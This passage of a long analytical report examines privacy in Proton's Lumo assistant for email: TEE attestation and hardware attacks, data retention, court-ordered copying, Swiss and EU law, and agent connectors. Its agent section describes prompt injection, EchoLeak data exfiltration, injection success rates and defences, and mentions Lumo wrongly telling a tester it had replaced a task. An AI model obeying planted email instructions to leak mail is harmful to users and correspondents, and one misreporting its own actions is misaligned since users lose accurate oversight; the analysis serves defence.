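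Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services, from 2025, and of no bug bounty for them. Proton is much larger and could afford both. But the failures still show how much work moving Lumo into TEEs would take, because every component that handles the text has to be inside the protected area and free of serious bugs.

### Attacks on the hardware

In the autumn of 2025, academic researchers published three physical attacks on TEEs, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each uses a small, inexpensive device placed between a server's processor and its memory. The attacks require physical access to the machine and, generally, control of its ordinary software.

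Battering RAM let an attacker read protected memory in Intel's older TEEs and get past attestation in AMD's. WireTap recovered the secret key that Intel's older TEEs use to sign attestation reports. TEE.fail did the same on newer Intel and AMD hardware and also undermined Nvidia's protected graphics chips, which rely on the processor's attestation. Stealing a signing key is especially serious because the thief can sign false reports that make an unprotected computer look like a TEE to Ben's laptop. Intel and AMD replied that their products were not designed to stop attackers with physical access.

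An operator can limit the damage from a stolen processor key by listing the processors it uses and having the app reject all others. Trail of Bits told Meta to control which processors it trusted, partly because AMD's technology does not fully protect against advanced physical attacks. Meta has since published the identities of its authorised servers in outside logs. A key stolen from an unlisted processor would then be useless against WhatsApp.

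That defence works against outsiders, but the operator has physical access to all the listed machines. In *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, an ACLU article criticising Meta's system, technologist Daniel Kahn Gillmor argues that confidential computing has "shaky foundations", especially against a company as powerful as Meta. He would rather keep any AI on the user's own device. Portnoy and Klosowski are also less concerned about AI that runs entirely on the device (*Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, 2026).

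This criticism also applies to Proton, which owns the servers that run Lumo. TEEs would protect Ben fairly well against hackers who broke in over the internet and against a single dishonest administrator, but less well against a determined effort by Proton itself. Still, Proton would have to attack its own hardware or publish altered software to read his prompts, whereas now it only has to change code on a machine that outsiders can't inspect.

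### Why the two guarantees are "incomparable"

E2EE is secure if a particular mathematical problem is hard and the software on users' devices works correctly, while a TEE is secure if the chip has no serious design flaws and nobody tampers with it during manufacture, delivery or use. Because these conditions are separate, Knodel and colleagues call the guarantees "incomparable". Either could fail while the other holds, the encryption through a mathematical breakthrough or the chip through a cheap device on the memory. A provider that replaces E2EE with a TEE changes the kind of security it offers, so it shouldn't keep calling the result E2EE.

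They add that experts have studied the common encryption methods for decades without finding a critical break in their confidentiality, but still regularly find flaws in TEEs. Green goes further and ranks TEEs well below encryption. That ranking seems right for an AI assistant, because the TEE is used in addition to encryption. Ben's email has to travel to the TEE through an encrypted connection, so an attacker can read it by defeating either the encryption or the hardware.

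The encryption itself may also be vulnerable. In early December 2026, the US National Security Agency urged operators of sensitive systems to speed up their move to newer cryptography, after AI companies privately disclosed discoveries that affect some methods now in use. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). British officials said there was no immediate threat. The connection between 1Password's apps and its enclaves uses an elliptic curve, so someone who records the traffic now might be able to decrypt it later. Encrypted email commonly relies on the same two methods, so the warning applies equally to ordinary E2EE.

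### Proton's reasons for Lumo's design

Proton acknowledges that, ideally, even the language model would be unable to read a user's messages. It calls homomorphic encryption the most promising way to do this but rejects it as too slow, citing experiments in which a reply took more than a day. It then argues that people avoid security tools that are hard to use, so a practical system protects them better. Proton instead encrypted the route to the model server (U2L encryption) and the saved conversations. It does not mention TEEs.

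*Implement TEE-Based Confidential Computing for Lumo Inference*, a request on Proton's feedback forum, calls this a "false dichotomy". The customer who posted it asks Proton to adopt TEEs and correct its security documentation, and cites Confer as proof that TEEs can run a chatbot at normal speed. One commenter says good open-source versions of the technology already exist. The page shows no reply from Proton.

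The customer is right that Proton left out the main alternative. Apple had been using Private Cloud Compute since 2024, and it let a phone check the server's software before sending it anything. Biderman and colleagues had also published their results before Lumo came out. Proton's claim that Lumo's protection was "much stronger than anything else on the market" is therefore hard to accept, although most of the chatbot apps it compared Lumo with did offer less protection.

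However, the customer and the commenters expect too much of TEEs. A TEE would rely mainly on hardware rather than on the "cryptographic enforcement" that is missing, according to the post. One commenter wants surveillance to be "structurally impossible", but no TEE can guarantee that when the operator has physical access to the machine.

Other AI companies are exploring this approach. Pattern Labs and Anthropic have written about using TEEs to protect both users' data and AI models, and Miller reports that OpenAI was testing private inference in November 2026. If Proton followed them, it would also need to publish the code that runs on its model servers. Otherwise, Ben's laptop could only confirm that Lumo was running a program that nobody outside Proton had examined.

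## What does a promise to keep nothing cover?

Ben's laptop can't check what Lumo's model server does, so he has to trust Proton about what happens to the dentist's email after he gets his summary. In *Lumo privacy*, Proton promises a "no-logs policy" under which it erases the data after each answer. But a server can also leave copies outside its logs.

### Where copies can remain

| Place | What could remain | What deletion takes | Who could check |
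|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | The email and the answer | Overwriting the memory | An auditor with access to the server |
| Model cache | Numbers that reveal the text | Clearing the cache after each request | An auditor; outsiders can look for clues in response times |
| Crash reports | Whatever the program was handling | Removing text before the report is saved | For the app, anyone who inspects its code; for the server, an auditor |
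| Debugging and performance logs | A prompt that a programmer chose to record | Recording no text, and an expiry date for the rest | An auditor |
| Abuse-monitoring store | Suspicious chats, or all recent chats | An expiry date that also binds the reviewers | An auditor |
| Backups | Anything the provider saved to disk | Waiting for the backup to expire, or destroying its key | An auditor |
| Saved chat history | The whole conversation | Deleting it from the server and every device | The user, on their own devices only |
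| Training data | The email, and its effect on the model | Deleting the file and retraining the model | Hardly anyone |

An auditor sees the server as it is on the day of the visit, and the provider could change it a week later.

When a program finishes with part of a computer's working memory, it usually just marks that part as free, and the old contents stay until something overwrites them. In 2024 Trail of Bits showed that on some AMD, Apple and Qualcomm graphics chips, one program could read data another had left in memory, and used this to reconstruct a chatbot's answers. An operating system that runs short of memory may also move some of the contents to disk, where they can survive a restart. A provider that promises to keep nothing has to turn off this transfer to disk or encrypt the disk with a key that is lost when the machine shuts down.

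### The model's own cache

While a model writes an answer, it stores two lists of numbers for every token at every layer, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new word. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, each list holds 1,024 numbers of 2 bytes each. That comes to

32 × 2 × 1,024 × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes per token,

or about 66 MB for a 500-token email that would take up 2 KB as plain text.

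The server can clear this cache after the answer or keep it for the next question. Lumo's app resends the whole conversation every time, so the provider has an incentive to keep the cache, which would let the server skip nearly all of the repeated work.

Anyone who has the model can turn the numbers in the cache back into text. In the first layer of a model like Llama, the numbers for a token depend only on that token and its position. An intruder can compute them for each of the roughly 128,000 tokens the model knows and see which one matches. So a provider that keeps the cache for an hour is keeping a readable copy of the email for that long.

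Proton describes its model server as "memoryless", which would rule out reusing a cache between requests. An outsider could partly test this by sending the same long prompt twice. If the second answer started much sooner, the server would probably have kept something from the first request.

### Crashes, logs and abuse checks

Lumo's privacy policy allows its apps to send crash reports to Proton's developers through Sentry, an error-tracking program that Proton hosts itself. A report mainly lists the steps the app was carrying out, but it can include the data the app was working on. A crash on the model server would be more serious if the server saved a dump of its memory, because the dump could contain email from everyone whose request was running.

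Performance logs don't need to include any text from the conversation. An engineer can investigate slow answers using the time, the length of the prompt and an error code. However, a programmer could record whole prompts by accident, which 1Password's restrictions on logging guard against.

Abuse monitoring is harder to reconcile with a promise to keep nothing, because investigators want to see what a user wrote. The same Lumo policy lets Proton use "the data mentioned above", which includes users' inputs, to detect fraud and abuse, and it sets no time limit. Proton could check a prompt in memory and keep only the account, the type of abuse and the date. That record would still reveal something about the content, but far less than a stored chat.

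Proton's promise also doesn't bind other companies. If Ben turns on web search, Lumo may send a simplified version of his request to a search partner. The partner could keep a question about the dentist's proposed treatment after Proton has erased its own copy.

A company can't easily remove one record from last month's backup. A common solution is to encrypt each record with its own key and destroy the key when the user deletes the record, but this only works if no backup contains a usable copy of the key. The model server shouldn't need backups of users' text. Proton does need backups of saved chats, but it stores those chats as ciphertext that only Ben can unlock.

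### Why deletion can't undo training

Training changes a model's parameters slightly after each batch of text. Suppose a provider trains a model on Anna's email, *a*, and then on another text, *b*. Write θ₀ for the parameters at the start, *g* for the adjustment that a text calls for, and η for the size of the step. Then

θ₁ = θ₀ − η *g*(θ₀, *a*)

θ₂ = θ₁ − η *g*(θ₁, *b*).

A model that had never seen Anna's email would have ended up at θ₀ − η *g*(θ₀, *b*). Reversing the first adjustment gives θ₀ − η *g*(θ₁, *b*) instead, because the provider calculated the second adjustment on a model that Anna's email had already changed. If the provider makes a million more adjustments, her email influences all of them.

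The only exact remedy is to go back to θ₀ and retrain without the email, which can take weeks on expensive machines. Cheaper "unlearning" methods approximate this, but it's hard to prove that nothing of the email remains. Kaspersky's *Privacy settings in ChatGPT* warns that neither turning off training nor deleting an account removes what a model has already learned.

This matters most for a shared model, because models sometimes repeat their training text word for word, and a stranger could receive a line of Anna's email. If a provider trained a separate model for Ben alone, it could delete that model along with his account. Knodel and colleagues' objection to training also concerns shared models.

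Proton doesn't train on Lumo chats, with one exception. Users who get an answer from Apertus 1.5, a model developed by Swiss universities, can choose to send feedback, which Proton anonymises and shares with the research teams to help improve the model. If the feedback includes a conversation about Ben's mail, it could include Anna's words too, and the tests of redaction software above give little reason to think anonymising would reliably hide her identity. The universities have published earlier Apertus models for anyone to download. If they released a later version the same way and it had learned private information, nobody could recall the downloaded copies.

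### A retention schedule

Under the GDPR's storage limitation rule, Article 5(1)(e), a company may keep personal data in a form that identifies people only for as long as its purpose requires. The rule sets no number of days, so each company has to choose its own limits and be able to defend them. For an assistant like Lumo, a reasonable schedule might look like this.

| Item | Limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
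| Email and answer in the server's memory | One minute after the answer | The model needs them to write the answer |
| Model cache | One minute after the answer | Keeping it longer only saves computing time |
| Server memory dumps | Never created | One dump could contain many people's mail |
| App crash reports, without message text | 30 days | Developers need time to find and fix the fault |
| Performance records (time, length, error code) | 7 days with the account number, then totals only | Engineers may have to trace a fault that a customer reports |
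| Abuse records (account, type, date) | 90 days | Staff need to recognise repeated abuse and hear appeals |
| Saved chats, encrypted | Until the user deletes them | The user wants to reread them |
| Backups of saved chats | 30 days after deletion | Disks fail |
| Text sent with feedback | 90 days | Staff need to work out why an answer was bad |
| Users' mail as training data | Never collected | Deletion could not undo its effect |

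A limit is too long if the company could delete the data sooner and still achieve the purpose for keeping it. Thirty days is too long for crash reports if developers fix nearly every fault within a week. The company can keep the performance totals indefinitely, because the rule covers only data that can identify someone. Ninety days may be too short for abuse records if Proton has permanently banned the account and the owner appeals in the fourth month.

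The cache is a less clear-cut case than the table suggests. A provider could argue that it needs the five-minute cache to answer Ben's next question quickly, and fast replies are a benefit. But Proton says Lumo works without a cache between requests, so Proton at least would struggle to argue that one is necessary.

Saved chats are the most awkward item because Ben has a reason to keep them for as long as he likes, but they also contain information about Anna and the dentist, who had no say in whether the chats were saved. The regulation's preamble suggests either a deadline or a periodic review, so the app could ask Ben once a year whether to delete chats he hasn't opened.

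The GDPR also requires companies to tell people how long they will keep data, or at least how they decide. Lumo's policy gives neither for crash reports or abuse detection. Publishing a retention schedule would easily fix that.

### What Gemini, ChatGPT and Lumo keep

Google has separate terms for personal accounts and organisations. Its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, updated in summer 2026, covers the personal Gemini app, which can connect to Gmail. A second page, dated May 2026, covers the Gemini features built into Gmail for businesses, schools and public bodies. OpenAI sets out the limits for ChatGPT, which can also connect to Gmail, in its help page on deleting chats and its FAQ on consumer data.

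| Assistant | Normal retention | Shortest option | What can outlast deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini app, personal | 18 months | 72 hours | Chats seen by human reviewers, for up to three years |
| Gemini in Gmail, organisations | 90 days to indefinite, as administrators choose | Users delete chats themselves, if administrators allow it | Feedback, for up to 18 months |
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Temporary chats, which OpenAI may keep for up to 30 days | Chats that OpenAI has de-identified or must keep for security or legal reasons |
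| Lumo | Readable text until the answer is complete; encrypted history until the user deletes it | Guest chats, erased when the session ends | Feedback on Apertus answers, with no stated limit |

The 72 hours apply when a user turns off a setting called Keep Activity. Google says it needs the chats for that long to answer follow-up questions, to protect its users and the public, and in case a system fails. Human reviewers may still look at them for safety reasons. When the setting is on, Google also uses the chats to train its models.

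Giving feedback can undo the protection of turning Keep Activity off. If Ben rated one answer with the setting off, Google could collect the last 24 hours of his chats, including anything Gemini had fetched from Gmail, and keep it for up to three years. Google disconnects reviewed feedback from his account, but that doesn't remove names from the emails. To satisfy the storage limitation rule, Google would have to show that it needs identifiable mail for three years, which looks difficult.

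Organisations get better terms on training, since Google doesn't train on their content without permission. They can also encrypt some documents and messages with keys that Google doesn't hold, but Gemini then can't use that material.

ChatGPT may also keep user data outside the chat history. According to an OpenAI help page quoted in Digital Applied (2026), connecting Gmail may create "an indexed copy" that OpenAI keeps in sync with the mailbox. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* also lists connected apps such as Gmail among the sources ChatGPT can use to remember things about a user. Deleting a chat about a dentist appointment could therefore leave the dentist's email in the index and the appointment in ChatGPT's memory.

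Lumo has the strictest terms of the four if Proton's servers work as described. Google and OpenAI openly keep readable chats for days or months, so a court could request those chats.

### Could a court make Proton start copying?

Proton can't hand over text it has deleted, but it has the text during inference, so a court could order it to save Ben's future requests. This would be simple to engineer. Lumo's backend can't read his requests, but Proton knows from his login which ones are his. It could send them to a second server with the same private key, which could write each one to disk without changing how Ben's app behaves.

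Courts have made companies do similar things, though never, so far as is publicly known, to an assistant like Lumo.

In 2013, the FBI wanted to monitor the metadata of one customer of Lavabit, a small Texas email company. Court papers later confirmed that the customer was Edward Snowden. Because Lavabit encrypted its connections, the FBI demanded the private TLS keys, which protected all of Lavabit's roughly 400,000 users. The founder, Ladar Levison, offered to extract the data for the one account himself, but prosecutors refused. He then supplied the keys on paper in tiny print, and a judge fined him $5,000 a day until he complied. Levison handed over a usable copy and closed the company in August. In 2014, an appeals court upheld the penalty because he hadn't raised his main objections in time, and did not decide whether the government may demand such keys.

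Lumo also has one key that opens everybody's requests, so an order for that key would expose far more people than the suspect. But Proton could offer a narrower alternative more easily than Levison could, because its server can copy one account's requests. Proton is also outside the direct reach of an American court.

Tutanota, a German company now called Tuta, encrypts ordinary incoming mail when it arrives, much as Proton does. In 2020, a court in Cologne ordered it to copy new unencrypted messages sent to one account used for blackmail before encrypting them. Tutanota had to build this function because its appeal didn't suspend the order. Mail already in storage and end-to-end encrypted messages stayed unreadable.

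This is the closest precedent for Lumo, because Tutanota could read the text only as it passed through and the court made it keep a copy. That order applied only to mail that arrived afterwards, but a similar order for Lumo could expose much older messages. If Ben asked about an old disagreement with Anna, his laptop would decrypt her messages from 2021 and send them to the server, which would save them for the police. The Tutanota order could not have exposed those messages, because they were end-to-end encrypted.

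The analogy is weaker in law. German orders of this type cover telecommunications, and a question to a language model may not count as telecommunications because no person receives it.

In May 2025 a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times, which was suing OpenAI over copyright, argued that the chats might contain evidence. OpenAI called the demand "sweeping and unnecessary" and stored the data where only a small legal and security team could reach it. A district judge rejected its objection in June. The two sides then agreed that OpenAI could stop preserving new chats from 26 September, and the court approved this in October. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved. In a separate ruling, the court ordered OpenAI to give the newspapers 20 million chats, with identifying details removed.

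The court order stopped OpenAI from erasing its users' chats, even though the users had done nothing wrong and many had deleted their chats precisely because they didn't want anyone to have them. A promise to delete chats within 30 days therefore depends on no court intervening before then. But the order only made OpenAI keep chats it already had on disk, and Proton says Lumo never writes chats to disk in readable form.

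An older American case suggests this difference may not always be enough. In 2007 a court in California ordered TorrentSpy, a file-sharing search engine, to save visitor details that passed through its servers' working memory, even though the company had turned off logging. The judge reasoned that data in memory was already "stored". TorrentSpy blocked American visitors instead of complying, and later lost the copyright case.

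### Swiss and German rules

Swiss law is stricter with telecoms companies, which must keep customers' metadata for six months, than with companies that provide services over the internet. The Federal Administrative Court ruled in 2021 that email services are not telecoms companies, so Proton is exempt from that requirement. Proton must still allow lawful surveillance and give the authorities the metadata it has. A Swiss order can also require it to start recording information about a single account, as the case of the French climate activist showed.

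The government has been trying to extend these duties. *VÜPF revision* (Bodoky, 2026) reports that the original draft would have required services with more than 5,000 users to store data such as IP addresses, and those with more than a million to keep further metadata for six months. Heise's *Surveillance* adds that services would have had to identify their users and help the police decrypt content. Proton threatened to leave the country, and said in July 2025 that it would not put its AI servers there (Swissinfo, *Proton does not trust Switzerland to host its AI servers*, 2025).

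Parliament then demanded a thorough revision and a new consultation. A second draft in May 2026 raised the threshold for the heavier duties, but the industry association Swico argued in a September column, ICTjournal's *OSCPT* (2026), that the changes were still insufficient. The government had not adopted the new rules by then.

The government has confirmed that the duty to remove encryption does not apply to end-to-end encryption in messaging services, according to Internet Society's *Positive Development in Swiss Surveillance (VÜPF and VD-ÜPF) Framework Debate*. This exemption should protect Anna's email on its way to Ben, but it may not protect Ben's request to Lumo, because Proton holds the key to U2L encryption and declines to call it end-to-end.

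Proton is a Swiss company, but in Lumo's policy it promises to disclose data only on a binding request from "the competent German authorities". The policy already included this clause when Proton launched Lumo in 2025. The clause suggests that the model servers are in Germany, which would make the Tutanota case relevant to Lumo.

The German clause may also be too narrow now. The EU's E-Evidence Regulation became binding on 18 August 2026, as Baker McKenzie (2026) had announced, and lets investigators in one member state demand data directly from a provider in another. A French prosecutor may no longer need to go through the German authorities. Swiss companies faced a conflict because Swiss criminal law forbids them to carry out certain acts for a foreign state without permission. On 28 October the Swiss government introduced permits, valid for up to two years, for companies that receive such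 orders. *Schweizer Tech-Unternehmen dürfen Kundendaten direkt an EU-Strafverfolgungsbehörden herausgeben* (Steiger, 2026) names Proton among the companies that can apply.

The EU regulation covers only data that a provider has already stored when the order arrives, and it doesn't require providers to decrypt anything. A French prosecutor could use it to make Proton hand over Ben's account details and his encrypted chat history. An order to start copying his requests would have to be based on national law, most likely German or Swiss.

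## What changes when the assistant can search, use tools and act?

When Ben pastes the dentist's email into Lumo, he chooses the text, and Lumo can only write an answer. Lumo Desktop's connectors turn Lumo into an agent, a language model that can operate other software. The model writes a command, such as a mail search, and the app on Ben's laptop runs it. The app adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which writes either another command or the final answer.

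Agents make Proton's promise harder to keep because the model's commands, rather than Ben's choices, determine which messages go to Proton's server. A task can also run while he is away from his desk, and some commands send text to other companies.

The app presumably resends the earlier results at every step, so the loop repeats disclosures even if Ben never asks a follow-up question. If the model opens 20 emails of 500 tokens one at a time, the server processes

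500 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 105,000 tokens of email,

although the emails contain only 10,000. Fetching all 20 with one command would avoid most of this.

### A summary every morning at eight

Suppose Ben sets up Proton's example of a daily summary of important mail. He also asks Lumo to look up anything he should know, save a to-do list in Google Drive and answer messages about appointments. One morning, his dentist offers him a root canal appointment on Thursday. Anna writes that she will be in hospital that day and needs him to look after her children.

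| Where text could go | What it could contain | Who could read it there |
|---|---|---|
| Proton's model server | Senders, subject lines and the messages the task opens | Proton, during processing |
| A web search partner | "Root canal recovery time" | The search company |
| Google Drive | "Thursday: Anna in hospital, look after children" | Google |
| The dentist's Gmail account | "Ben can't come on Thursday because a friend is in hospital" | The dentist and Google |
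| Lumo's saved chats | The summary, and perhaps the emails | Only Ben |

Rudra asked Lumo where the results of a scheduled task would appear, and Lumo answered that they arrive as chats, which fits the last row.

Anna's email was end-to-end encrypted, but Google could now learn about her hospital stay from two places without anyone breaking any encryption. Ben might not notice the disclosure until he read his sent mail.

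Scheduled tasks also raise the question of where the keys are kept. Anthropic runs scheduled tasks for its Cowork agent remotely, so they work while the user's computer is asleep. Its coding tool also offers local tasks, which Anthropic says run only while the app is open and the computer is awake. Lumo's mail tasks presumably have the same limitation, because Bridge decrypts the mail on Ben's laptop. Proton would need a working key to his mailbox on its own servers to summarise his mail while the laptop is off. It could then no longer say that it can't read his stored mail, which would be a worse loss than an occasional missed summary.

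In *What is proactive AI* (October 2026), Proton itself warned that users give up privacy to agents that act without a prompt, such as Meta's Muse. Less than seven weeks later, it released scheduled tasks for Lumo. These are more predictable, however, because they follow instructions that Ben wrote in advance.

### Instructions planted in an email

Prompt injection is text planted in something an assistant reads, which the assistant wrongly treats as instructions. It works because a language model receives Ben's request and the emails as one sequence of tokens. Training makes the model more likely to follow the request and treat the emails only as material, but doesn't guarantee it. In an interview for *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), Adir Gruss of the security company Aim Security compared an agent with this weakness to a person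 who does everything he reads.

The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together put a system at risk: it has access to private data, reads text that an attacker can influence, and has some way to send data out (*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, 2025). Ben's morning task meets all three. It meets the second because anyone who knows his address can send him text that the model will read.

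Encryption doesn't stop an attacker from sending the assistant malicious instructions by email. Proton encrypts the email like any other, Bridge decrypts it, and the assistant reads the plaintext. A trusted execution environment (TEE) wouldn't help either. Remote attestation could confirm that the server was running the expected program, but that program can still follow the attacker's instructions.

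End-to-end encryption prevents Proton's servers from checking some messages for planted instructions. When the dentist's email arrives from Gmail, the servers scan it for spam and could look for planted instructions at the same time. A message from another Proton user is already encrypted when it reaches the servers, so any check has to happen after decryption, on Ben's laptop or on the model server.

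### EchoLeak

In January 2025 Aim Security found a flaw of this kind, which it called EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Word and Teams. An outsider could send an employee an email that made Copilot leak information it had access to, including other emails, spreadsheets and chats. The employee didn't have to interact with the message.

Microsoft took five months to fix the Copilot flaw, and Gruss told Goldman that this was very long for such a problem. The company tried a fix in April but found related weaknesses in May. It then repaired Copilot on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and rated the flaw critical, according to SecurityWeek. Aim published its findings on 11 June, after the repair. Microsoft said no customers had been affected, and *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study, reports no known use by real attackers.

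Microsoft had tried to protect Copilot against prompt injection by filtering out planted instructions and restricting where it could send data, but the researchers got past both defenses. Zero-access storage would not have stopped the attack, because Copilot was working on readable text that the employee was entitled to see.

### How often do such attacks work?

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which people made 272,000 attempts to mislead agents built on 13 models. Some attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 (about 60 of 12,000 attempts) to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates understate how often agents took harmful actions, because an attack generally had to meet further conditions to count as a success, such as concealing itself from the user. Gemini took the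 harmful action in about 16% of attempts.

*LivePI* (2026) tested attacks on AI agents through several routes, including email. One of the attacker's goals was to get the agent to forward a summary of private mail to an outsider. Attacks through email succeeded 2% to 20% of the time, depending on the model. Stronger models, especially Claude Opus 4.6, were considerably safer, but the researchers doubt that better models alone will solve the problem.

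*LongPIBench* (2026) includes a task much closer to Ben's, in which a model only has to summarise email. The researchers tried five simple kinds of planted text and a sixth that worked far better.

| Model | Success of the five weaker attacks | Success of the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0–2% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 0–3% | 69% |
| Apertus 8B | 31–37% | 76% |
| Qwen3 8B | 89–92% | 97% |

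A model can therefore look almost immune until somebody tries a different approach. All four models are old or small, and the best models of late 2026 probably do better. None of these tests covered Lumo, but it runs on open models, including a newer version of Apertus, so its users can't assume that results for Claude apply to Lumo.

A low success rate also gives limited protection for email, because an attacker can easily send more messages. If each message had an independent 0.5% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in 100 messages would be 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that resists one message will usually resist similar ones. Still, an attacker can keep trying, and Ben may never see the failed attempts.

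AI companies still treat prompt injection as an open problem. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the security company Gray Swan held its prompt injection competition again in August 2026 and has since added a three-week bounty for attacks on agents already in commercial use.

### Asking Ben before each action

EconoTimes reports that Lumo Desktop lets users decide, for each connector, whether actions run automatically, require approval or are blocked. Users can also turn off individual tools from a menu in each conversation. If Ben requires approval for sending mail, he can read the reply to the dentist and delete the part about Anna before it is sent.

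Approval works only if the user reads what he is approving. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports on one week of use of Amazon's coding agent. Kiro asked for permission before 15.8% of its actions, and users said yes 97.1% of the time. So for every 1,000 actions, users saw 158 requests and refused about five. They started 13.4% of sessions with approvals turned off entirely. Most of the requests may well have been harmless, but someone who has approved 30 in a row is unlikely to read the next one carefully.

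Kiro now has a second model approve routine actions, block those it judges unsafe and ask the user about the rest. This reduces interruptions, though the second model can also make mistakes. For mail, a simpler rule would probably work better. The app could let the agent search freely but always ask the user before it sends anything to another person. Most people wouldn't get these requests often enough to start approving them without reading.

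### Nobody is there at eight

Approval is awkward for a scheduled task because Ben may still be in bed when the request appears. Mistral, a French AI company, tells users in *Schedule tasks* to authorise the necessary actions in advance, but recommends that unattended tasks only read and summarise. Anthropic says a Cowork task that needs permission may wait for an answer or finish without the tool.

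Lumo Desktop gives scheduled tasks their own permission settings. Ben can let Lumo draft replies while he is watching, but not during a task scheduled for eight in the morning. This is useful, but he has to know which tasks are running. If Lumo wrongly told him it had replaced a task, as it did in Rudra's test, the old task could keep running with broader permissions than the new one.

### Read-only access and allowed destinations

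Read-only access stops an agent from sending or deleting mail. It would also have limited the unreleased agent that could write mail-sorting rules, whose traces Belfiore described. A bad rule is worse than a bad reply in one respect, because it keeps misfiling new messages until somebody notices.

But read-only access to mail doesn't stop the agent from sending what it has read through another tool. *Silent Egress* (2026) tested an agent that could fetch web pages, using a small open model. Text planted on a page caused the agent to contact an attacker's server in about 88% of runs, but it never did so in 120 runs with harmless pages. If the agent working on Ben's task can read his mail and open any web address, it could leak the mail through a web request even though it can't send email.

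Restricting where the assistant can send data closes more of these routes. Mistral lets a company give its finance team's assistant access to internal data but not to the open web. Data can still leak through a service that the restrictions allow. In EchoLeak, the data left through a Microsoft address that Copilot's rules permitted. Google Drive could pose a similar problem for Ben if the agent could save a file in a folder he shares with other people.

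For the morning summary, the safest settings in Lumo Desktop would let the agent read mail and block everything else, including web search, other connectors and sending. A planted instruction could still make the summary wrong, for example by causing the agent to leave out a warning from Ben's bank. It would be very hard for an attacker to use the instruction to send Ben's mail to a stranger, as long as the app doesn't load images or links from the web when it displays the summary. Proton's model server would still receive the text of the mail, because these controls don't change where the model runs.

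Developers can also build defences into the agent, but the strictest ones make it less useful. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compared several defences on GPT-4o mini, an old and fairly weak model.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 70% |
| PromptArmor, which looks for planted instructions and removes them | 12.5% | 75% |
| CaMeL, which keeps untrusted text from changing the agent's plan | 5% | 32.5% |

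CaMeL comes closest to the separation between instructions and data that Gruss wants, but in this test it completed fewer than half as many tasks as an unprotected agent. The drop might be smaller for a morning summary, which needs few steps.

Outsiders have little evidence of how Lumo Desktop performs under such attacks. Goodtech reports that Proton originally designed the tools to meet its own staff's security requirements, but Sneddon notes that Proton's chief executive, Andy Yen, drew criticism for describing an employee's request for time to do security testing as "loser thinking". Neither fact establishes how thoroughly Proton tested this product. Published results from tests with planted emails would be far more informative.

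### Does mail stay on the computer with an outside assistant?

Before Lumo Desktop, some Proton customers used small connectors, written by independent programmers, to pass mail from Bridge to an outside AI assistant. The connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking assistants to other software.

Considus' *Proton Bridge MCP, AI access to Proton Mail that stays local* (2026) describes a tool released in July that searches and reads mail, extracts text from PDF attachments and can send replies. Considus promises that it runs "locally so no message leaves your computer". In *protonmail-mcp-server*, de-Blanck describes a similar tool as connecting Claude to Proton Mail "without your email ever leaving your machine".

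These claims are true of the connectors, which get the mail from Bridge on the same laptop and never send it to their makers. But the connector passes the message to the assistant, which has to include it in the model's input. Claude's models run on remote servers, so when Ben asks Claude about the dentist's email, the text leaves his computer and Anthropic could technically read it. The promise holds for the whole setup only if the model also runs on his laptop.

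A connector like this protects Ben better than Lumo does if it uses a local model, because no server handles readable text. If it uses a cloud model, his mail goes to another company, which sets its own retention terms. Considus' connector can also disclose more than Lumo's, which, according to Lumo, can't read attachments.

The makers of these tools try to guard against prompt injection. By default, Considus' connector can attach files from only one folder, because a request to attach something may come from another person's email. It also requires confirmation before sending, but Considus describes this confirmation as part of the command, which the model writes. Asking the user separately would be safer. Another connector, listed in the software directory Glama, does this, so an email can't cause the model to approve sending on the user's behalf.

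Defaults vary, however. Glama's *Proton Mail Bridge MCP* entry describes a connector whose read-only setting is off by default. In one of its products, Anthropic initially sets every tool from a custom connector to "Ask each time". The maker of another connector warns, in Glama's *proton-mail-mcp* entry, that the connector gives an AI model read and write access to mail and that "email is attacker-controlled input".

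### Meredith Whittaker's objection

Meredith Whittaker, the president of Signal, objects to giving agents this much access. At the South by Southwest conference in March 2025, she described an agent that finds a concert, buys tickets, puts the date in a calendar and messages the user's friends. It would need access to the user's browser, credit card, calendar and messaging app. Whittaker argued that it would have to read all this data unencrypted and would almost certainly send it to a cloud server for processing. In her view, this breaks down the separation between apps and the operating system that keeps one program out of another's data. An agent on the recipient's device could read a message even if Signal had encrypted it.

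Proton could reply, as it argues for Lumo in general, that people want these tools and will use less private ones if privacy companies refuse to build them. Some customers were using connectors to link Proton mailboxes to outside assistants months before Lumo Desktop existed, which supports this argument. An agent also doesn't need access to everything. Ben can give one task read-only access to mail and nothing else, and a small model on his laptop could do some of the work without a server.

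This is a good answer to the claim that every agent must have sweeping access, but it does little to protect Anna. Few people will install a connector by hand, whereas a feature that Proton advertises to its customers could send far more of her messages to a server. Whittaker's objection applies most strongly to another part of Lumo Desktop, its ability to run shell commands, which are typed instructions that control a computer directly. Unless the app confines them, these commands can open any file that Ben's account can open, including other apps' files. A task that reads email from strangers should never have that permission.

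## Whose consent is needed, and how should it be asked for?

Ben controls every permission in Lumo Desktop, but other people wrote most of his mail. He can accept the risk of sending his own words to Proton's model server, but nobody has asked Anna or the dentist whether they accept it for theirs. Their emails may also describe people who have never written to Ben, such as Anna's children.

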